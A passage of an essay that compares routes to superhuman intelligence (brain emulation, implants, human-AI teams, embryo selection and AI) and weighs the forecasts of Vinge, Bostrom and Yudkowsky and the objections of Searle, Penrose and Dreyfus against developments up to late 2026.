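Continuity can also depend on facts that have nothing to do with intelligence. Chalmers imagines uploading a man named Dave without destroying his brain. The biological Dave would naturally regard himself as the original and the digital one as a copy. On one theory of identity, a person survives as whatever later being is most closely related to him, so the digital Dave would be Dave only if the biological one no longer existed. The same program, with the same abilities, could then be either Dave or a new artificial mind, depending on whether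 the biological Dave was still there.

The most useful way to tell whether a Singularity needed strong AI is to disconnect the added part and see what it can do alone. The memory implant Maria got at forty is useless by itself. But if engineers connected the implant she has at sixty to a keyboard, and it could run her laboratory and match people in every other area, it would be strong AI no matter whose head it was in. If it could do very little without her, it would not be strong AI, however much of the processing it handled.

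A human brain might still be essential. In his 2010 notes, Vinge paraphrased the writer David Brin's suggestion that computers could become "a kind of neo-neocortex", with the brain supplying desires and goals. Such an implant could do 99% of the work and still stop when the brain stopped. But if an engineer could replace Maria's wishes with a written list of research questions and get equally good results, her brain was not adding much intelligence. The test has to allow small substitutions like this one. Otherwise any AI would count as an enhancement if its manufacturer added a lock that opens only for a living brain.

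By this test, an emulation is AI because it works without the original brain. If it matches a human in every area, it is strong AI, so Chalmers's classification is better for deciding whether a Singularity needs AI. The editors may be right that emulations would inherit human values, but that would make them an unusual and perhaps safer kind of AI.

### The present state of emulation and implants

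Nobody has yet emulated a human brain or made an implant that raises a healthy person's intelligence above the normal range. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with roughly half a billion connections between cells. A human brain has about a million times the volume of that sample. Even a complete map would not be enough, because an emulation also has to reproduce what the cells do. Dennis Bray, another contributor to the collection by Eden and colleagues, concludes from the brain's biochemistry that a working emulation may require much more than a model of neurons and synapses.

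Implants have been more useful so far, but mainly for repairing losses. Turner and Schneider wrote in 2020 that researchers were developing brain chips primarily as treatments. One laboratory was working on an artificial hippocampus to help people with severe memory impairment form new memories. In June 2025, a team at the University of California, Davis reported on a man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become almost impossible to understand. His implant picked up signals from his brain as he tried to speak, and a computer turned them into a synthetic voice almost immediately. Listeners understood nearly 60% of the words, compared with 4% when he spoke without it. The implant made him much easier to understand, but it would not improve the speech of someone who can already speak clearly.

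### Networks and chess teams

People can also work with computers without connecting anything to their brains. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that superhuman intelligence can arise only from this kind of partnership. He reasons that intelligence depends on rich and constant interaction with the outside world, so a program shut inside a computer could not become superhuman just by redesigning itself. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the Global Brain.

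This is a reasonable objection to an isolated program, but it doesn't show that the network must include people. Cameras, robots and automated laboratories can also connect a program to the world. Vinge noted in 2010 that the human side of the network is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow. The human share of the Global Brain might therefore shrink as Maria's did. Heylighen's argument holds only if people keep adding something that the machines cannot supply.

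In his 1993 essay, Vinge proposed that some chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers. Programs could already beat almost every human player, and he wondered how a person might use that power to get "something even better". He hoped these contests would encourage research on intelligence amplification, as computer chess had encouraged research on AI.

The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov introduced a version of this idea in 1998 (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*). In a series of tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of humans and programs outperformed both the best humans and the best programs (Shoresh, 2024, *Modeling the Centaur*). Players said they had learned where their own judgement was better than the program's, even though the program was the stronger player overall. This was amplification as Vinge had imagined it, since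 neither partner could have played so well alone.

In human-computer chess teams, the human's role changed as the programs improved. At first, people concentrated on strategy and left tactics to the computer. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), drawing on Kasparov's account, reports that they later did more "quality control", checking that the computer's moves suited their broader plans. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite evidence that skill at chess came to matter less, and skill at choosing and tuning the programs more. They also point out that when a program is far better than a person at choosing moves, the person has few chances to improve its choice but can still spoil it.

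Shoresh simulated a human-AI chess team to see whether such teams could still have an advantage. He paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself, and found a high potential for teamwork in principle. A neural network learned to recognise which partner had the advantage, and did this better than an expert. This suggests that different styles of play can complement each other. But a program played the human's part, and another program made the best captain, so the result does not show that the team needs a person.

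### What people add to AI

Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish two ways of measuring what a team gains. If P is performance, H the human and A the AI, then

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60 of 100 cases correctly, an AI diagnoses 90, and the two together diagnose 80. The augmentation is +20, the team's gain compared with the doctor alone, and the synergy is −10, its loss compared with the AI alone.

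An amateur who copies every move from a modern chess program gets enormous augmentation but no synergy, because the pair plays no better than the program alone. One might call the pair superhuman at chess, since it plays better than any human ever has, but all the ability is in the program. Vinge's amplification is a separate route from AI only if it produces synergy.

The newest evidence suggests that human-AI teams rarely outperform the better partner working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, which would put a typical assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted ones. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better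 partner alone. The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, in studies that mostly used older kinds of AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the 2024 results depended on which partner was stronger. The team gained 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the history of chess, where people helped most while programs still had weaknesses a good player could recognise.

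These are averages over very different tasks, and some teams do achieve synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the person and the AI divided the work, though their analysis can't show that the division caused the improvement. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the analysis, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis included only peer-reviewed experiments, many of the AI systems were probably out of date by the time it appeared. Newer systems are more often the stronger partner, so synergy may become rarer unless people get better at dividing the work.

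People can also keep some of what they gain from a machine after they stop using it. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, and taught them to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters performed better afterwards, without the program's help. The improvement belongs entirely to the players, since there is no added part to disconnect. But it was an improvement in expert knowledge, and it did not make any of them as strong as AlphaZero.

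AlphaZero is not strong AI, because it plays only a few board games. A scientist might use separate specialised programs to prove theorems, predict the shapes of proteins and design experiments. If she chose the problems and carried ideas from one field to another, she might surpass every unaided human without strong AI. This is the most convincing form of Vinge's amplification, but it depends on the programs remaining specialised. If one program learned to do all their work and hers too, it would be strong AI, and the experiments on teams suggest that her help might only make its results worse.

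## Is AI merely the easiest route?

People who call AI the easiest route to superhuman intelligence may mean that it will arrive first, cost the least, improve fastest once it arrives, reach the highest level of intelligence in the end, or be the easiest to steer towards a result people want. One route need not be the easiest in all five senses. Suppose a company develops a pill next year that makes anyone who takes it slightly more intelligent than Newton, and nobody ever manages to improve the recipe. The pill would be first and probably cheapest, but taking more of it would not make anyone more intelligent still.

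Calling AI "merely" the easiest route adds the claim that the other routes would have led to the same outcome with enough time and money.

### Vinge's case for amplification

In 1993 Vinge thought AI was the harder route. He called intelligence amplification "a much easier road" to superhuman minds, which suggests that it should arrive sooner and cost less. His reason was that human beings already embody solutions to the hardest problems in making a mind, so anyone who extends a person doesn't have to work out "what we really are" and then build all of that. In his hill-climbing project, for example, the person looking at the display notices the promising regions, so nobody has to program a computer to do it.

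Vinge looked to biology for precedents. A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms drives evolution. Vinge admitted that this support was conjectural. The crystals are also an awkward example for him, because living things no longer seem to need them. If the analogy holds, a superhuman mind might begin with people and later do without them.

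A mind that works may still be very hard to extend. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky told the science journalist John Horgan that he did not expect the first superhuman minds to come from people merging with machines. He compared the idea to fitting a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, which engineers could not attempt until a century after the first cars and which would still leave the horse slower than a car. The comparison is a stronger argument against implants than against Vinge's displays and networks. Those are more like a cart hitched to the horse, which people used thousands of years before cars, although it did not make the horse run faster.

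Vinge also assumed that the builders of an AI would have to understand the human mind first. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) described a way to avoid most of that work. A machine with enough computing power, the right learning rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input could learn much as a child does. Its builders would need to find a general method of learning, but not to know how people recognise a face or follow a joke.

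Bostrom's evidence that such a method exists came from the brain's flexibility. When researchers redirected visual signals into the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, it became sensitive to visual features. In people who went blind early in life, the visual cortex can help process the touch of Braille. If one area of cortex can take over another's function, the brain probably relies on a few learning rules rather than a separate inherited design for each ability. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscience would work out enough of these rules by about 2012.

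Bostrom was right about learning but less so about neuroscience. He thought that backpropagation, the usual way to train artificial neural networks, worked for small networks but scaled badly to large ones. Engineers now use it to train the largest models. Yudkowsky came closer, since he expected the first strong AIs to draw no more on neuroscience than the first airplanes drew on the appearance of birds.

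The advantage Vinge saw in amplification, that it starts from what human minds have already achieved, turned out to help AI too. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their builders could use the results of human thought without knowing how people think.

### What machines can do that brains cannot

Engineers can copy a trained machine, whereas every person has to learn separately. Bostrom's 1998 paper applies this to single skills as well as whole minds. Once one AI excels in a field, later ones can load its program or connection strengths and immediately reach the same level. He concluded that the achievements of artificial minds add up in a way that human achievements mostly don't.

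In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the list of advantages. Digital minds could have more hardware, communicate faster, carry out more sequential steps in a given time, copy themselves, be edited precisely, share one set of goals and reason with fewer biases. Muehlhauser and Salamon noted that a person cannot use a hundredfold pay rise to work a hundred times as many hours a day, but a group of copies with the same goals could, if the work can be divided. Their list covered brain emulations as well as AI designed from scratch, so they were comparing digital minds with biological ones.

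Speed is AI's simplest advantage. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) estimated that an artificial neuron could work a million times faster than a biological one. A mind that much faster than ours would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. Even without better software, an AI would think four times as fast after three years if its hardware doubled in speed every 18 months.

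Being able to inspect and rewrite a machine is a real advantage, but a smaller one than it sounds. Engineers can read and change every number in a neural network, which no surgeon can do with a brain, but working out what the numbers mean is harder. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that his team was turning to more limited tools. Developers therefore improve their models mostly by training them further or building new ones, and only occasionally by editing them the way a programmer edits code.

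AI researchers can at least learn from their mistakes quickly. A laboratory can train a small model, find within a week that the idea behind it was bad, and delete it. Nobody can experiment on children that way, so researchers who work on genetic enhancement can test far fewer ideas per decade.

Most of these points concern how fast a route improves after it has produced a capable mind. They don't show that AI would produce such a mind first, because engineers can't copy a brilliant machine geneticist until they have built one. The exception is quick experiments, which help from the start. Researchers who can try a thousand ideas a year, most of them bad, are more likely to find a good one than researchers who have to wait two decades for each result.

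### How far can each route go?

Bostrom has consistently held that machines can go further than brains. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he wrote that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex, however much people enhance it. But in his book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, he also thought that genetic technologies might eventually produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has yet lived, and that biological enhancement could probably reach at least a weak form of superintelligence.

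He was less hopeful about drugs and implants. He considered it implausible that adding a chemical to a healthy brain could raise intelligence dramatically, because a brain depends on many finely balanced processes, especially while it is forming. His objections to implants, which *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* quotes at length, begin with the risks of infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. His deeper objection was that an implant would give a healthy person little that a screen does not. The retina already takes in nearly ten million bits per second, which the visual cortex interprets very well. A faster connection would not help unless the rest of the brain could also think faster, and upgrading the rest of the brain would amount to building an artificial general intelligence. That machine would not need to be inside a person's head, since "a computer might as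 well have a metal casing as one of bone."

One reader replied that the eye only takes information in, and that people send it out far more slowly. An implant that read a person's intentions directly might therefore help even if it did not speed up their thinking. The same reader thought that hybrids could be ahead for a while, when machines could replace only some of the brain's work. This is plausible, but it makes implants a transitional stage, which is close to Bostrom's view.

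Yudkowsky argued that the limits on intelligence are high because the brain performs poorly as a physical device. He told Horgan that signals travel along nerve fibres at about a millionth of the speed of light, and that each synaptic operation gives off about a million times as much heat as physics requires. He saw no reason to think that the brain's software was any closer to optimal than its hardware. He thought human intelligence was special mainly because it is the lowest level at which a species can build a computer, and that if a lower level had been enough, people would have been discussing AI at that level instead.

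Part of his evidence supports enhancement just as well. Humans did not need vastly bigger brains than chimpanzees to become far more intelligent, and von Neumann did not have a vastly bigger head than other people. Evolution kept producing useful changes to the brain, so there may be more for geneticists to find, as Bostrom concluded in his book. He thought humans were probably "the stupidest possible biological species" able to start a technological civilisation, and had filled that role because they got there first. Slow nerve fibres limit how intelligent biological brains can eventually become, but they don't show that brains have already reached that limit.

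Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that machines have greater potential and that implants are unlikely to win, but they disagreed about how people would get to a thinking machine. In 2009 Bostrom thought that approaches inspired by the brain were more certain to succeed eventually, because researchers could copy piece by piece the one system already known to be intelligent, though an unnatural or hybrid design might get there sooner. In his book, he added that emulation would probably give more warning than AI, because everyone can see scanners and microscopes improve, while AI might depend on a single unexpected insight. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could time AI at all. He said that nobody had a graph of progress towards the point at which AI could strongly improve itself, so nobody could know how near that point was.

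Vinge and Bostrom both considered which route people could most easily control. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer, but admitted that it had not. Bostrom thought the most attractive order was to enhance people first and let them oversee the arrival of machine intelligence.

### The forecasts and the record

| Forecast | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
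| Good, 1965: more likely than not, an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Bostrom, 1998: computers reach 100 trillion operations per second, a low estimate for the human brain, between 2004 and 2008 | Right: IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed this by October 2005 |
| Bostrom, 2008: less than a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2033 | Undecided |
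| AI researchers in a survey that The Conversation cites, 2014: a 50% chance by 2050 of AI that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person | Undecided |
| Bostrom's book, 2014: no emulation of a human brain for about 15 years | Right so far |
| Bostrom's book, 2014: genetic enhancement unlikely to affect society much before 2050 | Right so far |

Bostrom reached the last forecast by adding up estimated delays: five to ten years to find the relevant genes, ten years for many parents to start using the technology, and 20 to 25 years for the children to grow up. The total is 35 to 45 years, which gives a date between 2049 and 2059. More than half of that time is children growing up, so even someone who rejected his view of genetics entirely could accept most of the sum.

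AI has moved much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate at which it grows nearly sixfold in the nine months of a pregnancy. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

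Yudkowsky had said that no graph of progress towards self-improving AI existed. METR's measure is perhaps the closest to one, although it doesn't show where the threshold for self-improvement lies. A model that reaches 27 hours on this measure still fails half the tasks of that length, and being able to complete long programming tasks is not the same as having general intelligence.

In mathematics, the change is easier to see without a graph. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs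 in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Generations of exceptionally intelligent people had failed to solve these problems.

AI has also begun to speed up AI research, the kind of feedback Good had in mind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. People still choose much of what the models work on, so the process does not yet run by itself.

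Over the same period, enhancement has produced a commercial embryo test with a predicted gain of about seven IQ points and implants that restore some speech to people who have lost it. It has not made any healthy adult more intelligent than unenhanced people can be.

AI advanced earlier and faster than intelligence amplification, which is clear even without a precise definition of intelligence. It is still uncertain whether the event Vinge predicted will come by 2030. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Patel has written that he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. If Patel is right, Vinge's window will have been about the right length, although Vinge thought amplification was the easier route.

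Vinge was still partly right about amplification. People do better at many tasks with a computer's help than without it, and far more of them have that help now than in 1993. But he expected amplification to be easier than AI, and it now increasingly depends on AI. He did write that work in either field would often have uses in the other.

### Was AI the cheapest route?

AI's lead partly reflects how much people have spent on it. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, puts private investment in AI in 2025 at more than twenty times its 2012 level, with six times as many research teams. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in a single year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). Bostrom's book suggested that someone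 could in principle write the first self-improving AI on an ordinary personal computer. Nobody has shown this is impossible, but AI hasn't advanced that way.

So AI came first even though it was not cheap. Bostrom's 1998 paper, which helps to explain why, says that every step towards superintelligence brings enormous economic payoffs, because people want better computers and more useful software whether or not anyone ever builds a superhuman mind. Vinge thought that each advance in automation gave such a strong competitive advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. A company can sell this year's model and spend the money on next year's. A clinic can also sell embryo selection, but both the clinic and the parents have to wait about two decades to learn whether it worked.

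AI's success is therefore weak evidence of what a comparable effort in biology would have achieved. If governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the genetics of intelligence since 1993, researchers would presumably have much better genetic scores, and perhaps a way to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. There would still be few enhanced adults, because money can't make children grow up faster, and a child born in 2005 would only have turned 21 in 2026. AI would probably have been faster even on equal budgets, though its lead might have been smaller.

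The record also doesn't rule out the other routes. A child selected as an embryo in 2025 is still too young to show whether the selection worked. Bostrom predicted that no one would have emulated a human brain by 2026, but he still thought that emulation was feasible in the end. Inferring that enhancement is impossible would be as much of a mistake as inferring in 1980 that AI was. AI had turned out to be harder than its pioneers had thought, but Bostrom argued in 1998 that the disappointments of the 1970s and 1980s proved only that computers were then too weak, with about as much power as an insect's brain.

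### Routes that depend on one another

Vinge's routes are more likely to fail together because most of them rely on better computer hardware. But dependence between routes can also raise the chance of success, because progress on one can unblock another.

*A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* includes a diagram with arrows from biological enhancement and better organisations to AI and emulation. Bostrom explained in The Conversation that more intelligent people would make faster progress in computer science, so biological enhancement would lead machines to overtake people sooner rather than let people keep up. In his book, he adds, as Good and Yudkowsky had suggested earlier, that enhanced people might be able to build a thinking machine even if ordinary people never could.

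Emulation leads towards AI in a similar way. Bostrom thinks researchers trying to copy a brain would probably learn some of its principles before the copy worked, and use them to build a machine that only loosely resembled a brain. If they finished an emulation first, there might be a second transition, from emulations to AI. *Superintelligence 27*, which summarises a later chapter of his book, suggests that this second transition should be less explosive, because the world would already contain many fast minds when it began.

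AI can also advance biology. Bostrom's 2009 essay lists human enhancement and uploading among the technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly. Weaker AI is already being used for some of the groundwork. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 AI agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that a researcher called it essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with the model. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system did. Whoever deserves the credit, the search shows how quickly AI can look for biological tools, but finding such a system is still far from enhancing human intelligence.

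At present, AI can help intelligence enhancement much sooner than enhancement can help AI. An AI that improves predictions of the effects of genes can be useful to a clinic within months, whereas a child selected as an embryo in 2026 will not be working on AI until about 2050. By Bostrom's reasoning, enhanced people would speed up AI, but they will probably arrive too late to do so unless AI progress stalls for decades.

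Suppose AI stalls at a level where it can simulate the effects of thousands of genetic changes but can't run a laboratory or hold a sensible conversation. Biologists use it to design a safe treatment that gives a woman called Ruth the first superhuman mind. A route is defined as the technology that first produces superhuman intelligence, so Ruth's route was enhancement. This would be a Singularity without strong AI, but Ruth's enhancement would have been impossible without weaker AI, so it would be wrong to call AI merely an easier alternative to the route she took.

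In the reverse case, enhanced scientists build the first superhuman machine. If they are no more intelligent than Newton, AI is the route to Vinge's event and enhancement helped. If they are already superhuman, the event has happened before they switch the machine on.

### Do the routes lead to the same result?

AI and intelligence enhancement can both lead to a singularity by Vinge's definition, which requires only that technology create greater-than-human intelligence. Someone who cares about that alone can call AI merely the quickest route. But the routes are not interchangeable if they produce different kinds of minds. *SRG 4* reports Bostrom's view that the route might matter a lot even if the resulting minds have similar abilities.

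An enhanced person starts with human motives. Someone who read a draft of Vinge's 1993 essay warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge took the warning seriously and wrote that evolution had taught people to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". *Superintelligence 27* raises the same doubt about emulations, since people are often not very nice and human nature may not be a good template.

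A built mind has whatever motives its makers manage to give it. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom thought that humanity's future might depend on those motives, particularly the goals built into the first self-improving AI. But the makers' control is far from complete. According to Lindsey's update, attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Nor are today's systems built from nothing in Vinge's sense, since they learn from human writing, which contains much of the aggression he called "fang and talon". Built motives therefore do differ from inherited ones, but they are not simply alien.

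Amplification and AI differ more clearly in who takes part. Vinge's best hope was that people would become their own successors, and he valued amplification because it "allows our participation in a kind of transcendance". If machines become superhuman and people stay as they are, people take part only as makers and bystanders. Vinge did not think people would remain in charge. He thought a machine of the kind Good described would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

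However, not every form of enhancement lets people take part. Embryo selection can't enhance a woman who is already forty in 2026. If it eventually leads to superhuman people, she will be a bystander, just as she would be if AI reached superhuman intelligence first, although her great-grandchildren might not be. Gene editing in adults or a very good implant might include her, but these forms of enhancement seem least able to produce a large gain. The people best placed to take part in a biological Singularity have not been born yet, and a child whose parents decline the technology would be left out without having a choice.

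The difference between the routes may also fade with time. Bostrom expected most of them to lead eventually to machine superintelligence, and Vinge thought that even an enhanced person would not remain recognisably human. He argued that a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing or begin to repeat itself. Once it had grown enough, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" He expected strongly superhuman minds to share thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves, which might make it hard to tell which of them had once been people. If he was right, the choice of route matters most in the early decades, when the most intelligent minds might still include someone who remembers being an ordinary human.

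## Do arguments against machine minds refute the Singularity?

If no machine can ever have a mind, people may never reach superhuman intelligence through AI or brain emulation. That wouldn't rule out enhancing human intelligence biologically, for example in embryo clinics, because nobody doubts that human brains can think. Yet many critics believe that the impossibility of machine minds would refute the Singularity. Vinge remarked in 1998 that the objection he had met most often in conversation was that nobody could make an artificial mind equal to a human one.

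### Searle, Penrose and Dreyfus

Searle's best-known argument is about a man who knows no Chinese and sits alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back symbols that are excellent answers. The people outside think he understands Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand either, because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules. Now suppose that a couple who used embryo selection have a daughter who learns Chinese in a month. Searle's argument gives no reason to doubt that she understands it as other speakers do, since he took it for granted that brains produce understanding.

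Penrose's argument starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of mechanical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had argued in 1961 that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so the human mind must be more than a machine. Penrose likewise held that no computation can reproduce human thought, and he suspected that the difference lay in undiscovered quantum physics. The neuroscientist Christof Koch objected in 2008 that there was no compelling evidence that brains use the special features of quantum mechanics. If Penrose is nevertheless right, every healthy brain uses the physics that computers lack, and an improved brain would use it too.

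Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in 1965, distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. A driver knows that a red light means stop and can state the rule, but she also knows how to recognise her sister in a crowd and can't state a rule for that. As Braga and Logan (2017) explain in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, Dreyfus thought that human expertise rests mainly on unconscious know-how, which nobody could turn into formal rules for a computer. Enhanced people would have this know-how without anyone needing to turn it into rules.

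Progress in AI has weakened some of these arguments more than others. Dreyfus was right about rules, but engineers avoided the problem by training networks on examples, and computers now recognise faces very well. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 show that a computer can settle questions that defeated generations of mathematicians, whatever kind of insight it lacks. They do not refute Penrose, who was arguing about what computation can do in principle. No such achievement counts against Searle, whose argument was about understanding, not performance.

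People could still improve their brains even if all three arguments are sound. At most, the arguments limit what an implant can contribute. If Penrose is right, an implant that runs ordinary software can't do whatever part of thinking is not computable, so the living brain would still have to do it.

### Replies to the critics

Chalmers's main reply is that a Singularity in his sense does not require AI to be a computer program. He points out that Penrose regards the brain as a mechanical system, though one that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can capture. Dreyfus could likewise accept that the brain is a machine that doesn't work by applying rules to symbols. In either case, engineers might be able to build an artificial system that uses the same processes. In reply to Searle, Chalmers argues that a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not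 it was conscious.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord put the objection in terms of computing theory. He placed ordinary computers in one class, and devices that can solve problems ordinary computers cannot in a higher class. He argued that nothing in the lower class can create anything in the higher one, and that human beings belong to the higher class, so AI will never catch up. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the lower class, in which case an AI could be far more intelligent than Einstein and still belong to it. He added that an AI able to manipulate the physical world might build a device of the higher class from natural processes that no computer can imitate. If Bringsjord is right about human beings, enhanced people would already belong to the higher class.

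Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that the brain is not a mechanical system, perhaps because an immaterial mind does some of the thinking. This objection comes closer than the others to threatening enhancement, since improving neurons might not improve an immaterial mind. But brain injuries can make people much worse at reasoning, and genetic scores predict some of the differences in people's test results. Even someone who believes in an immaterial mind has to accept that the condition of the brain affects how well a person thinks.

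Yudkowsky gave a more practical answer in his contribution to Hanson's 1998 discussion. He wrote that people who want to build an AI "can cheat". They can borrow from DNA, watch brains develop, and even build the AI out of human neurons if there turns out to be a fundamental gap of the kind Penrose described. If ordinary people can't build an AI, enhanced people might be able to.

If writing a program that thinks is merely very difficult, an enhanced programmer may manage it, but if it is impossible, only using neurons would help. Searle should not object to a machine made of neurons, since he allowed that a machine with the causal powers of a brain could think. Vinge had made a similar suggestion in 1993, when he proposed composite systems that would rely on living things for features nobody yet knew how to build into hardware. Both suggestions were ways to complete a machine, although an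 enhanced person could be the superhuman mind without building anything.

Some of Chalmers's critics doubted AI for reasons that come close to supporting enhancement. Susan Greenfield feared that AI would leave out understanding, Heylighen that it would leave out the body, and Chris Nunn that it would leave out culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. An enhanced child would have a body, a family and a language anyway.

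### Objections that apply to enhanced people too

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that nobody can design a mind better than a human one without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution require neither. Embryo selection also works without them, because a clinic can choose embryos by a statistical score without knowing what most of the genes do. The objection is more serious for implants. Andrew Schwartz, who had shown that monkeys can control robotic arms through chips in their brains, told Horgan in 2008 that nobody had any idea how the brain encodes memories. Surgeons would probably need to know that to improve a healthy person's memory or reasoning.

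Another objection is that intelligence is not one measurable quantity. Chalmers admits that his argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Without that assumption, it is unclear what it means for either a machine or a person to be more intelligent than Newton. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that any measure will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. Dennett's worry is also less pressing for enhanced people, because a human-centred test suits humans.

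Comparing intelligence does not always require a single scale. If a woman were better than every unenhanced human at every intellectual task, we could call her more intelligent without weighing the tasks against one another. We would need to weigh them only if her gains were uneven, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect an AI's to be.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* raises a different difficulty. It argues that the main function of thinking is to predict the future and plan accordingly, and that a huge increase in the power to think need not make predictions correspondingly better. Suppose, for example, that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather twice as accurately then extends the forecast by only two days, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately extends it by about twenty. The paper is about synthetic intelligence, but the same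 limit would apply to a meteorologist with enhanced intelligence.

Hanson's doubt that any mind would be beyond human understanding also applies to every route to a Singularity. Damien Sullivan took a similar view in the 1998 discussion, comparing the difference between minds to that between computers with large and small memories.

| Objection | AI | Brain emulation | Implants | Embryo selection |
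|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a program is not understanding (Searle) | Applies, but only to its understanding | Applies, but only to its understanding | Does not apply to the person | Does not apply |
| Computation cannot reproduce human thought (Penrose) | Applies to ordinary computers | Applies to ordinary computers | Limits the added part | Does not apply |
| Rules cannot capture skill (Dreyfus) | Applies to systems built from rules | Does not apply if engineers copy the neurons | Limits an added part built from rules | Does not apply |
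| Designers must understand the mind (Aleksander) | Applies less to trained systems | Applies less to a close copy | Applies to ambitious implants | Does not apply |
| Intelligence is not one quantity | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| More thinking need not bring much better prediction | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |

Diminishing returns, if they occur, would slow improvement by any route. Jeff Hawkins, whose company was developing computer memory modelled on the human neocortex, made a related objection in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 issue on the Singularity. He argued that exponential growth always meets a limit because it uses up matter, energy and time exponentially. He said that a singularity in which machines design machines in a rapid, exponential rise in intelligence would never happen. But he also expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps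 quickly, which would be a Singularity by Vinge's definition.

### Critics who had AI in mind

Braga and Logan define the Singularity as the idea that computers will one day be more intelligent than the people who made them, and they argue that it is false. Their central claim is that a computer has no sense of self and therefore no purposes of its own. Without purposes, they argue, it can't have the curiosity, imagination, emotions, values or humour on which human intelligence depends. They describe the computer as a logic device that extends human intelligence but has none itself.

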